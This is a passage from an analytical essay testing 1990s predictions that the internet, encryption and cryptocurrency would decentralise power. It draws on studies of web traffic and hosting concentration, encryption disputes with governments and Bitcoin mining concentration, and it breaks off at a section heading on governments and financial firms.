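George Gilder, an American writer on technology and economics, argued in *Life After Television* (1994, first published in 1990) that computers joined by fibre-optic cable would end traditional television and telephony. In a 1994 magazine article, archived in Elon University's database of predictions, he wrote that personal computers would "unseat the emperors of the mass media" within ten years. Every household would be able to reach as many people as a broadcaster, on networks with "no center at all". If he was right, by about 2004 no company should have been able to decide what large audiences saw.

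The manifesto *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994) forecast changes beyond the media. It argued that cheap knowledge "destroys economies-of-scale", the cost advantage that big producers have over small ones. Dyson, Gilder and colleagues expected monopolies to turn into competitive markets and bureaucratic organisations to die out. Their main example was IBM, which had more than half of the world computer market in 1980 and then lost ground to start-ups. If the forecast was right, big companies would shrink, or at least none would stay dominant for long.

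Elon University also has passages from *Being Digital* (1995) by Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab. He expected media barons to be "grasping to hold onto their centralized empires", and predicted that by 2005 Americans would spend more hours online than watching network television. He also thought established writers would need publishers less and less. His example was John Markoff, the journalist who had called the personal computer an equaliser. If one internet user in 200 paid two cents for each of Markoff's 100 or so stories a year, he would earn $1 million a year without The New York Times. That would take 500,000 readers, and so 100 million people online, far more than there were in 1995. Quartz puts the number of users at 361 million by 2000, which would have been enough.

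The legal scholar Yochai Benkler made the most careful forecast in *The Wealth of Networks* (2006). In its opening chapter, *A Moment of Opportunity and Challenge*, he pointed out that about a billion people owned the equipment needed to produce and distribute information. He expected volunteers to produce a much larger share of what people read and used, as they were already doing with Wikipedia and free software. He also expected that money would buy less attention online than in the mass media, and that the owners of media companies would find it harder to manipulate people. He added that there was "no guarantee" of this, because it depended on political choices over the next decade or so.

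The astronomer Clifford Stoll disputed such forecasts in Newsweek in 1995. He wrote that "No online database will replace your daily newspaper" and thought shoppers would always want to handle goods and talk to salespeople.

### Who gets the visits

In *The Internet Trap* (2018), the political scientist Matthew Hindman argued that the internet had changed who pays to reach an audience, and how, but had not made it cheaper. Putting something online costs almost nothing, but attracting readers and bringing them back is expensive, and big sites do it more cheaply per user. He had earlier analysed about three million American political web pages and found that a few sites dominated each topic.

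Benkler knew of such findings but thought the fair comparison for the internet was with television and newspapers. A few sites did get most of the attention, but sites also clustered by interest, so a good observation on a small blog could pass to a better-known one and then to a site with hundreds of thousands of readers.

Xavier (2024), in *The Web unpacked*, measured the concentration of web traffic using estimates for 254,661 websites from August to October 2023. Visits fell by a factor of about 15 for every tenfold drop in rank, which implies about 26 billion visits a month for the 10th most popular site, 110 million for the 1,000th and 460,000 for the 100,000th. Xavier's best estimate is that 3,000 of the roughly 354 million registered domains receive half of all visits, although the most cautious estimate is about 60,000. Alphabet, Google's parent company, received about 120 billion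 of an estimated 781 billion monthly visits, or 15%.

That is far less concentrated than American radio under NBC and CBS, so Benkler was partly right. But shares are much larger within single markets. Google received 79% of visits to search engines, YouTube (also owned by Alphabet) 61% of visits to film and television sites, and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, 52% of visits to social networks. These figures exclude phone apps, where people spend much of their time.

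A company's share of visits can also understate its power, since people use search engines to find other sites. In the American antitrust case against Google, the judge found that the company handled about 89% of searches in 2020 and 95% of those on phones. Advertising money has followed the audience. In 2024 Google took in about $265 billion from advertising, Meta about $161 billion and Amazon about $56 billion. In their best year, American newspapers together earned about $49 billion from advertising, before adjusting for inflation. These sums are hard to reconcile with Benkler's expectation that money would buy less attention online.

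Two companies also control how most people install software on their phones. Apple's App Store is the only app store available to ordinary iPhone users in the United States, and Google's store dominates Android phones outside China. Both usually charge developers 15% to 30% of digital sales.

### Who runs the machinery

Anyone can run a website from their own server, but most owners of popular sites pay a hosting company. Akiwate, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web*, examined the 10,000 most popular sites in each of 150 countries in May 2023. Their score adds up the squares of the hosting companies' shares of the sites, so the largest companies count most. Ten companies with 10% each would score 0.10, while one company with 60% and forty with 1% each would score about 0.36, despite there being four times as many companies.

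| Country | Companies hosting popular sites | Largest company's share | Concentration score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thailand (most concentrated) | 328 | 60% | 0.355 |
| United States (the median) | 834 | 29% | 0.136 |
| Iran (least concentrated) | 444 | 14% | 0.041 |

Cloudflare, an American company that speeds up websites and shields them from attack, was the largest provider in every country except Japan, where Amazon was. American companies served more of the popular sites than companies from any other country in all but five places. Akiwate and colleagues could see only which company delivers a site's pages to visitors, so some of Cloudflare's customers may store the original pages elsewhere and could switch fairly easily.

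This measure is a poor guide to the power of states. Iran is at the bottom of the table, and local companies host 65% of its popular sites, but the government, which shut off the internet for months in 2026, can give those companies orders.

The other layers of the web are concentrated too. *Measuring the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* (2021) found that five companies delivered the home pages of about 62% of the 10,000 most popular sites. Amazon and Cloudflare together handled the domain-name records, which tell browsers where to find a site, for more than 40% of those sites. *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (2021) reports that one hosting company moved 17 million unused domains to Google's cloud between 2020 and 2021.

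Browsers also check that a site has a security certificate from an issuer they trust. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) found that American issuers supplied most certificates in both the European Union and the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. This concentration is not clearly bad for site owners, since the most popular issuer's certificates are free. But browser makers have a great deal of power. When they stopped trusting the Dutch issuer DigiNotar, the Dutch government had to find new certificates for its own services.

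Amazon, Microsoft and Google have kept most of the market for renting out computing power while it has boomed. Together they had 61% of spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2023 and 63% two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). In the third quarter of 2026 they had 26%, 19% and 16% respectively, or 61% again, of a market worth $168 billion, according to Synergy figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). New entrants have gained some ground, but they include Elon Musk's SpaceX and the AI company Anthropic, which are themselves large companies.

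Outages at large providers show how many services depend on them. In October 2025 a failure at Amazon's data centres in Virginia knocked out Snapchat, the game Roblox and the encrypted messaging service Signal, among many others. *The Internet Runs on Names* (2026) cites a post-incident report that traces the failure to a race condition, in which automatic processes interfere with each other because of their timing. A month later a fault at Cloudflare kept people from reaching X and ChatGPT for several hours.

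A company can also withdraw its service on purpose. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler came back online about a month later with another host. The three companies could silence it only temporarily, which fits the Gilmore slogan about routing around censorship better than one might expect.

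### Who lost and who got in

The internet did weaken many of the companies the forecasters had in mind. Stoll was wrong about newspapers, whose circulation has fallen by more than half since 2000 in most developed countries, according to Quartz. Blockbuster, which once had more than 9,000 video rental shops, went bankrupt in 2010. Many travel agencies closed as people booked their own flights and hotels online, although hotels now pay commission to sites such as Booking.com instead.

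Americans' spending on recorded music fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to less than half of that in the mid-2010s, as people copied songs for free and bought single tracks instead of albums. Subscriptions to streaming services then raised spending again, and in 2021 it passed the 1999 figure, without adjusting for inflation. Three record companies still own the rights to most popular recordings.

Newspapers have also kept political influence after losing much of their income. In *Requiem for the World Wide Web*, a review of Hindman's book, Greenwell (2019) points to the British tabloids' campaign for Brexit and the part Rupert Murdoch's outlets played in the fall of an Australian prime minister. Hindman's argument about audiences may explain this, because a big publisher can still attract and keep readers far more easily than a lone blogger.

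New entrants displaced old firms, much as Dyson and colleagues expected, but then kept their positions. Greenwell retells Hindman's story of Campus Network, a student site that had hundreds of thousands of users soon after its launch in 2004 and in some ways offered more than Facebook. It closed in 2006, after Facebook raised money and hired faster. Facebook has been the largest social network for more than fifteen years.

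Independent writers and performers have gained as well. In 1995 few people could reach a large audience without an employer or a publisher, but now people earn a living from videos or newsletters they make at home. Negroponte's calculation for Markoff was close to what later happened on Substack, a newsletter service that had more than five million paid subscriptions in 2025 and takes 10% of what writers earn there.

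### Access or control?

Even for successful creators, YouTube decides which videos to recommend, what share of the advertising money to pay and whether they may stay. Creators who leave cannot take their subscribers with them. Substack writers are in a stronger position because email is an open system that no company owns, so they can download their readers' addresses and move to another service. But in 2023 Gmail's website drew 10.9 billion visits a month against 2 billion for Microsoft's live.com, so Google's spam filter strongly affects whether a newsletter reaches its readers.

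Wikipedia is the best evidence that the internet can decentralise control as well as access. Its volunteers write the articles and most of the rules, and a non-profit foundation runs the servers. Anyone may copy the whole encyclopedia and start a rival. In 2023 it had 56% of visits to dictionaries and encyclopedias. But among the 116 most visited sites, which receive about a third of all web traffic, Xavier found only one other non-profit, an archive of fan fiction. For-profit companies own the sites that receive 97% of the group's visits.

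For most people, the internet brought much wider access but little control. Xavier concludes that publishing a website is still easy, but visits are scarce and the platforms control them. A defender of Benkler could reply that readers in 1990 had no control over newspapers or television either, and that readers today have far more to choose from and can answer back. That is a gain in freedom, even if it gives readers no say over how YouTube works.

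### The competition cases

Governments have tried to limit these companies' power in court, with mixed results. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple and others to make it their default search engine. Google spent $26 billion on these payments in 2021. In September 2025 the judge banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Google appealed in January 2026.

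Another federal judge found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for technology used to sell advertising space on websites. The Justice Department asked her to make Google sell its advertising exchange.

Apple's main defeat came in a lawsuit over the App Store by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. In 2021 a judge ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple complied but charged a commission of up to 27% on those purchases too, and in April 2025 the judge held it in contempt. An appeals court upheld most of that ruling in December 2025 but allowed Apple to seek some commission. The European Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 over similar restrictions, and the Justice Department has sued it for monopolising the smartphone market. Epic also won a jury verdict against Google's app store in 2023.

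Meta won its case in November 2025, when a judge ruled that the government had not shown that the company holds a monopoly, since it now competes with TikTok and YouTube. The ruling gives some support to the idea that dominance online does not last, although YouTube belongs to Alphabet and TikTok grew within a very large Chinese company.

If these rulings hold, they will mostly help rival companies and app developers. As with AT&T, users will be able to choose between services but will have no say in how they are run.

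### The five tests

| Test | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Spread | Yes |
| Capability | Yes for publishing, but few people reach a large audience |
| Power relative to states | Not what these forecasts promised |
| Power relative to firms | Gained on newspapers, broadcasters and record companies, but a few platforms now set the terms |
| Durability after about twenty years | People can still publish cheaply, and the largest platforms of the late 2000s are still dominant |

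Gilder's forecast failed. Television networks lost much of their audience, but well after his deadline, and the networks that replaced them have very large companies at the centre. The forecast in the "Magna Carta" also failed, because online businesses turned out to have strong economies of scale, though it was right that new companies would topple old ones.

Negroponte's forecast came true in part. The cottage industries he predicted exist and many of the old empires shrank, but most of the new businesses depend on platforms owned by Google, Meta or Apple. He was also too early about television, since Americans did not watch more streaming than scheduled television until the 2020s. Benkler was partly right too. He was right about Wikipedia, free software and the number of people who can speak in public, but wrong that money would matter less. Stoll's counter-forecast failed, because online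 shopping and online news both took customers from the companies he thought were safe.

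## Did strong encryption put people beyond the reach of the state?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1980s and 1990s a small group of cryptographers and programmers forecast that it would protect ordinary people from large organisations, and some expected it to end governments' ability to tax and regulate. Winner's comparison with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, left open the possibility that people can sometimes hide from an organisation they cannot beat, and these forecasts are a test of that possibility.

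### How strangers can share a secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key, which was difficult if they had never met. Public-key encryption solves this by giving each person two keys. Anyone can lock a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key will unlock it.

In RSA, the best-known version, the recipient picks two prime numbers and publishes their product. If the primes are 3 and 11, the product is 33. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power 7 and divides by 33, and the remainder is 4. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the secret 7. Real products have more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to split one.

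In end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. Most websites encrypt a message only on its way to the company's servers, where the company can read it and pass it to the police.

### From private letters to the end of taxation

The cryptographer David Chaum was mainly worried about organisations pooling their records. In *Security without Identification* (1985), he warned of a "dossier society" in which computers could infer people's habits and associations from their everyday purchases. He proposed that people use their own pocket computers to give each organisation a different pseudonym. A shop could then confirm that a customer had good credit without learning their identity, and could not match its records with a bank's.

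Chaum also wanted to hide who was talking to whom. He illustrated his method with a guest who dines with two friends and hears from the waiter that one of the three has already paid. The friends flip a coin that the guest cannot see, and each tells the guest how it landed, but a friend who has paid says the opposite. If their answers match, neither friend paid. If they differ, one of them did, but the guest cannot tell which, even with unlimited computing power. The friends can send a message of any length by repeating the process.

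Chaum thought society had a choice that would become harder to reverse. The economy could become more centralised if organisations kept linking their records, but centralisation "might be reversed" if people could keep their dealings separate. He expected public demand for his kind of system to grow.

In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988), Timothy May predicted that encryption would let people trade without ever learning each other's legal names, and that this would completely change governments' ability to tax and regulate. He expected the technology to become "essentially unstoppable" within ten years. He accepted that criminals would use it, even for assassination markets, but thought this would not halt its spread. He compared it to printing, which he said had reduced the power of medieval guilds. In England, however, printing made one guild, the Stationers' Company, powerful.

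May founded a group called the cypherpunks in 1992 with Eric Hughes and John Gilmore, who coined the slogan about the internet routing around censorship. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, Hughes (1993) argued that governments and corporations would not grant people privacy "out of their beneficence", so programmers had to build it and give the code away. He predicted that cryptography would spread worldwide because laws stop at borders and nobody can destroy software once enough people have copies. But he thought privacy would become widespread only if people cooperated to use cryptography.

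These writers made two forecasts, and the second was much harder to fulfil. The first was that ordinary people would be able to exchange messages that no government or company could read, which required good software that people were willing to use. The second was that taxation and regulation would fail, which required people to earn, spend and trade anonymously as well.

### How the disputes of the 1990s ended

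The American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Companies could generally sell software abroad only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits long. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would take about a second to try every 40-bit key, but about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, which people abroad could legally buy and scan. In January 2000 the US government lifted most of its restrictions on exporting encryption, partly because American companies were losing sales to foreign rivals.

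The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993, would have encrypted telephone calls while preserving the government's access to them. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could forge the data that let investigators identify the right key, and so use the encryption while blocking the government's access. Few customers wanted a phone that the government could unlock, and the plan had failed by 1996.

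Officials had made a forecast much like May's, but they feared the outcome he welcomed. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told Congress in 1997 that widespread unbreakable encryption would devastate the bureau's ability to fight crime and terrorism.

### Narayanan's explanation

In *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1* (2013), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan asked why victory over these restrictions had done so little for privacy. He distinguished encryption for security from encryption for privacy. Encryption for security succeeded because all the parties want it. For example, when someone buys a book online, the buyer, the shop and the bank all want to protect the card number. Privacy is harder because one of the parties often wants the data.

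He thought the radical vision had failed mainly for lack of demand. Democratic governments rule roughly by consent, so few citizens want a technology that would overturn them. Systems such as Chaum's were also of little use until many people had joined. And even an anonymous market has to deliver physical goods, which the police can intercept.

This argument fits democracies best, since many people in autocracies would like to weaken their rulers. But the Beijing students given free tools to avoid censorship mostly ignored foreign news, so demand may be low there too.

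Narayanan thought the modest vision was more plausible but had also stalled. In *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 2* (2013), he described a project he had led at Stanford that let two friends know when they were near each other without revealing their locations to the company running the service. Explaining this to customers was nearly hopeless, because the claim sounded impossible and would make the app seem less trustworthy. Programmers also made mistakes with complex cryptography, and a 2009 study had found a textbook flaw in 11 popular web services.

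The economic obstacle was more serious, because many companies earned money by reusing personal data. Narayanan thought only regulation could change that. He also argued that cryptographers had misjudged whom people trusted when they designed systems that treated the service provider as an enemy. Most people used phones and software they could not inspect, and had little choice but to trust the companies that updated them.

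He made one testable prediction, that encryption would never succeed on consumer devices unless the handling of keys was "completely invisible". A 1999 study had found PGP essentially unusable for most people, partly because they had to manage their own keys.

### How encryption reached billions

Apple's iMessage, launched in 2011, handled encryption keys automatically. WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, finished switching on end-to-end encryption in April 2016 for more than a billion people, most of whom did not have to do anything. WhatsApp had more than three billion users by 2025. Meta made end-to-end encryption the default for personal chats on Facebook Messenger in late 2023.

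Hughes correctly predicted that programmers would write encryption software and give it away. WhatsApp's encryption came from the makers of Signal, a non-profit messaging app whose software is free to copy. But he expected too little from corporations. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, probably lost little money by encrypting messages, because it did not depend on reading them to sell advertising.

People gained access to encryption but little control over it. A WhatsApp user cannot change how the app works or stop Meta from removing its encryption. Signal's users have more freedom because anyone can inspect and modify its code, but far fewer people use it.

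### How states kept their reach

End-to-end encryption hides what people say, but often not whom they contact, when or how often. Chaum had warned in 1985 that phone companies were collecting such records, which could reveal people's associations. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Better design can reduce this exposure. When a grand jury demanded a user's records in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates when the account was created and last connected.

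Investigators can also read messages on the phone itself, where the recipient has to see them unscrambled. They may seize the phone, persuade someone in the conversation to cooperate, or install spyware. In 2020 French and Dutch police got into phones that used EncroChat, an encrypted service popular with criminals, and Europol counted more than 6,500 arrests over the next three years. The FBI secretly ran a similar service.

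These methods usually cost much more per person than reading unprotected messages. Suppose a hypothetical agency has $10 million. If reading one person's unencrypted messages costs $10, it can cover a million people. If getting into each phone costs $10,000, it can cover only a thousand. So encryption protects most people from mass reading of their messages, but it may do very little for someone the state particularly wants to watch.

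Governments can also order companies to help them. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), India requires large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message when a court or authorised official demands it in a serious case. Chinese law requires internet providers to help the authorities with decryption.

### Apple, Britain and the European Union

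Apple can open ordinary iCloud backups, which may expose messages that nobody could read in transit. Its Advanced Data Protection feature prevents this by keeping the keys to a user's backups on the user's own devices. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025, after the government secretly ordered it to preserve access to users' data.

The order became a dispute between governments. According to the judges hearing Apple's case (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), the American director of national intelligence announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to Americans' data. The Financial Times then reported that Britain had issued another order in September. Apple's first claim ended when circumstances changed, and it brought a second in July 2026.

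On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice of this kind (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). It did not decide whether the notice was lawful, but expects to consider that question in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson said that elected governments and judges should make decisions about public safety, not "the boardrooms of technology companies". Privacy campaigners object that a way in for the police can also let in criminals and foreign spies. There is some evidence for this. In 2024 Chinese hackers broke into American phone companies, including systems used for court-ordered wiretaps, and American officials responded by recommending encrypted messaging.

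Users outside Britain could still turn on Apple's feature on 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). So far this fits Hughes's point that laws against cryptography stop at the border, but British users lost the protection and had no say in it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed rules against child sexual abuse material that could have required services to scan encrypted messages. Services could do this through client-side scanning, where software checks a message on the phone before encrypting it. Negotiators have since provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content. An interim law adopted in July 2026 also exempts such content, but lets companies scan other messages voluntarily until April 2028.

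The negotiators still disagree about unencrypted messages. At least nine member states want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and adults grooming children. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and specific users, with prior approval. The campaigner Patrick Breyer (2026) reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. On 2 December, Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that important points remained unsettled before talks planned for 8 December.

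### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

Both forecasts assumed that the cryptography would remain secure. Chaum acknowledged in 1985 that nobody had proved the codes then in use to be secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how the company's researchers had used an AI model to find attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

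In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

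The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" on 2 December, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, because the NSA has to protect secrets that foreign governments will try to read for decades.

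The two companies therefore knew first, and they told the American government before the public. They consulted American officials on "what to disclose and when", and they are withholding their methods. Most people who rely on the affected algorithms still do not know which ones they are. States have had such secrets before. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key encryption in the early 1970s, before academics published it, and kept it secret until 1997. Now private companies hold this kind of knowledge before governments do.

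There is good reason to keep the methods secret, since publishing them would help attackers before other organisations had switched. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so an early warning may also give it an advantage. The new standards are public, and any programmer can use them. Signal added post-quantum protection in 2023 and iMessage in 2024, alongside their older encryption. If the weaknesses lie in the older way of agreeing on keys, messages with both protections should remain private, but anyone who has stored older encrypted messages might eventually read them.

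### What became of each forecast

| Test | Private messages | Taxation and regulation fail | Transactions without identification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | Yes, to billions of people | No, mostly a niche | No |
| Capability | Yes for the content of messages, but often not for records of contacts | In part, since people can trade anonymously but with difficulty | Never tried on a large scale |
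| Power relative to states | Gained against mass reading, with little gain for people under investigation | No gain | No gain |
| Power relative to firms | Some gain, though a few firms control the main apps | No gain | Lost, as firms linked their records |
| Durability after about twenty years | Too early to tell for the main apps | No gain to preserve | No gain to preserve |

The modest forecast has come true in part. Billions of people can send messages that the companies carrying them cannot read, which few people could do in 1993. But mass-market apps have offered this protection for only about ten to fifteen years, and the British case shows how quickly a company can withdraw it.

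May's radical forecast failed. Taxes in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, average about a third of national output, slightly more than when he wrote. In *Cyphernomicon*, his 1994 guide to the movement's ideas, May took credit for foreseeing anonymous email and reputation-based systems. Both appeared, but they did not affect government as he predicted. Whether digital money later revived his forecast is a separate question.

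Chaum hoped to reverse centralisation, but people did not adopt the system this depended on, so his idea was never tested. The demand he expected did not grow enough to change how companies did business. His warning came true, since a few companies now hold detailed records of what billions of people buy, read and search for.

The strongest form of Freeh's warning proved wrong. Police still catch criminals who use encryption, and violent crime in the United States is well below its 1997 level. But nobody can count the crimes that investigators would have solved if they could have read encrypted messages.

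## Did cryptocurrency take money out of the hands of states and banks?

Encrypted messages did little to stop governments taxing people, partly because most people still earned and spent money through banks, which keep records and obey court orders. Chaum and May had both wanted digital cash that would change this, but the company Chaum founded to sell it went bankrupt in 1998. Bitcoin, launched in January 2009, was the first digital money to become widely used without a company or government behind it.

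### Two forecasts and a doubt

*The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, argued that states depend on taxing wealth they can find and seize. In Kirkus Reviews' summary, the growing ease of moving assets electronically across borders would "preclude taxation". Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected the welfare state to crumble and central banks to lose control of the money supply as digital cash replaced paper. They also expected governments to fight back against people who avoided tax online. Kaza (1998), a Michigan state legislator, wrote in a review that the plot sounded like science fiction.

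Nakamoto (2008), whose real identity is still unknown, made a narrower claim in *Bitcoin*, describing a way to pay someone online "without going through a financial institution". Anyone can copy a digital file, so someone has to check that a payer has not already spent the same coin elsewhere. Banks do this by keeping the ledger. In *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, the email that announced the design, Nakamoto promised "No mint or other trusted parties" and said that participants could be anonymous. When a reader objected that cryptography would not solve political problems, Nakamoto agreed, but hoped to "gain a new territory of freedom for several years".

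Hal Finney, the programmer who received the first bitcoin payment, predicted in December 2010 that banks would return. He thought the network could never carry everyone's transactions, so people would use "bitcoin banks" that settled with each other. The network's capacity supports his view. At 3,000 payments per block and 144 blocks a day, it can handle 432,000 payments a day, so if the world's eight billion people took turns, each could make one about every 50 years.

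### How mining replaces the bank's ledger

1. A payer signs a message that transfers coins to an address, which works like an account number, and sends it to the network. Anyone can create an address without giving a name.
2. Thousands of computers called nodes check the signature and confirm that the payer has not already spent the coins.
3. Miners gather waiting payments into a block. They add a payment of new coins to themselves and a short digital fingerprint of the previous block.
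4. Each miner runs its block through a formula that produces a random-looking number, and keeps changing a spare part of the block until the number falls below a target. This is pure trial and error, so a miner's chance of winning depends on its share of the computing power.
5. The winner publishes its block. Other nodes can check it almost instantly, and miners start on the next one.
6. The software adjusts the target about every two weeks, so that a new block appears roughly every ten minutes.

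If two versions of the ledger exist, nodes follow the one that took more computing work. Someone who wants to cancel an old payment therefore has to redo its block and every later one, and overtake the version that everyone else is extending. If an attacker has a share *q* of the computing power, where *q* is below one half, and starts six blocks behind, the probability of ever catching up is (*q*/(1−*q*))⁶.

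| Attacker's share of computing power | Chance of ever catching up |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | About 1 in 530,000 |
| 30% | 0.6% |
| 45% | 30% |
| 50% or more | Certain, given enough time |

Miners who control a majority of the mining power could also refuse to process particular people's payments, though they could not spend those people's coins without their keys. The system is therefore only as independent as its miners, and mining is just one of the layers that enthusiasts call decentralised.

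| Layer | What "decentralised" promises |
| --- | --- |
| Protocol | No one can change the rules alone |
| Mining | No one can block or reverse payments |
| Holding | People keep their own coins, and no small group owns most of them |
| Trading | People can buy, sell and pay without an intermediary |

### Who makes the blocks

Miners usually label the blocks they produce. Gencer, Basu and colleagues (2018), in *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks*, counted the labels week by week for about ten months from July 2016. Bitcoin's four largest miners had more than 53% of the mining power on average. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, was slightly more concentrated, and three miners held 61%. In Bitcoin 16 miners had 90% of the power, and in Ethereum 11 did. Gencer and colleagues concluded that a fixed committee of 20 members could spread control more widely at far lower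 cost. Their figures probably understate concentration, because a large miner can use several labels to seem smaller.

Most of these "miners" were pools, whose members combine their machines and share the rewards. A miner with 0.001% of the computing power would win a block about once every two years on its own, so joining a pool gives it smaller but more regular income. Whether a pool counts as one party is debatable. Gencer and colleagues thought it should, because members can hardly tell when an operator is censoring payments. They also pointed out that members had not disbanded their pools on the three occasions when miners exceeded 51% of Bitcoin's capacity.

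In *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, Makarov and Schoar (2021) replied in effect that the size of a pool's members matters more than the size of the pool, because it has little hold over members who can easily leave. They used the public ledger to follow the rewards from most of the 20 largest pools to individual miners. By the end of 2020, about 50 miners, or 0.1% of the total, had close to half of the mining capacity. The number needed to reach half had been as high as 250 in early 2018. It tended to fall when the bitcoin price dropped, because small miners left first. Fifty miners would find it harder to collude than four pools, but they are still a small group for a system meant to need no trusted parties.

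Bitcoin mining remains concentrated in a few pools. Two of them, Foundry USA and AntPool, produced nearly half of all blocks in 2025. Ethereum stopped mining in September 2022 and now picks block producers in proportion to the ether they lock up as a deposit. One service, Lido, controlled almost a third of these deposits in 2023 and roughly a quarter in 2025.

China provided the best test of whether a government could stop Bitcoin. Makarov and Schoar estimated, from the exchanges where miners sold their coins, that Chinese miners had about 70% of mining capacity from 2017. They checked this method against data from April 2021, when the authorities cut power in Xinjiang after an accident and worldwide capacity fell by more than 35%. The miners who went offline had mostly used the exchanges that the method classed as Chinese. A month later, according to MIT Sloan, China cracked down on all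 mining and trading. Bitcoin's computing power roughly halved by July but recovered by the end of the year as miners moved abroad, and payments never stopped. Even the government with the most miners in its territory could not shut Bitcoin down. The largest share of miners then operated in the United States, many of them as listed companies that American courts could easily reach.

Control over Bitcoin's rules is more dispersed than control over mining. In 2017 more than 50 companies, and miners with over 80% of Bitcoin's computing power, agreed to double the maximum size of a block. Many users refused to run the new software, and the backers abandoned the plan that November. Anyone who runs a node can refuse a change, but most bitcoin owners do not run one. Gencer and colleagues also found that 56% of Bitcoin nodes were on hosting companies' networks.

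### Who owns the coins and who handles them

At the end of 2020, 2,258 addresses had at least 1,000 bitcoins each, and together they held almost half of all bitcoins. An exchange may keep thousands of customers' coins at one address, so this was not the proof of extreme inequality that many commentators took it for. Makarov and Schoar traced the source of each large balance and classified 1,154 of the addresses as belonging to intermediaries and 1,013 to individuals. They then added smaller addresses that had been inactive all year. On this basis, the top 1,000 individual holders had about 3 million bitcoins and the top 10,000 had about 5 million, more than a quarter of the supply. In a later presentation, Makarov and Schoar compared the top 10,000, about 0.014% of an estimated 71 million bitcoin owners, with the richest 0.1% of American households, who held about 16% of the country's wealth.

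The comparison is loose, since bitcoin is one asset and household wealth covers everything a family owns. Many of the coins may also be lost. Owning bitcoin gives holders no vote on the rules, so unequal ownership is mainly evidence about who gets rich. Ownership matters more in Ethereum, because anyone who deposits ether gains a say in which payments go through. Bitmine, a listed company, held 4.97% of all ether in November 2026, according to Basis Desk's *Judge Clears Peraire-Bueno Brothers in $25M Ethereum Wire Fraud Case* (2026).

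Trading came to depend on intermediaries quite early. Makarov and Schoar found that 90% of the volume on Bitcoin's ledger was people shuffling coins between addresses, often to make them harder to trace. From 2015 onwards, 75% of the remaining volume involved exchanges and similar businesses. Customers who leave coins with an exchange have to trust it much as they would trust a bank, usually with less protection. When the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing.

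Decentralised finance (DeFi) was supposed to fix this by using automated programs on a blockchain to handle trading and lending. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, argued in *DeFi risks and the decentralisation illusion* (2021) that the need for governance makes some centralisation inevitable. Someone has to decide what to do when a program has a bug or market conditions change. According to Forkast, the bank also thought DeFi mostly supported "speculation and arbitrage". Central banks have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the point about governance holds for any program that people can still change.

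### How governments and financial firms moved in

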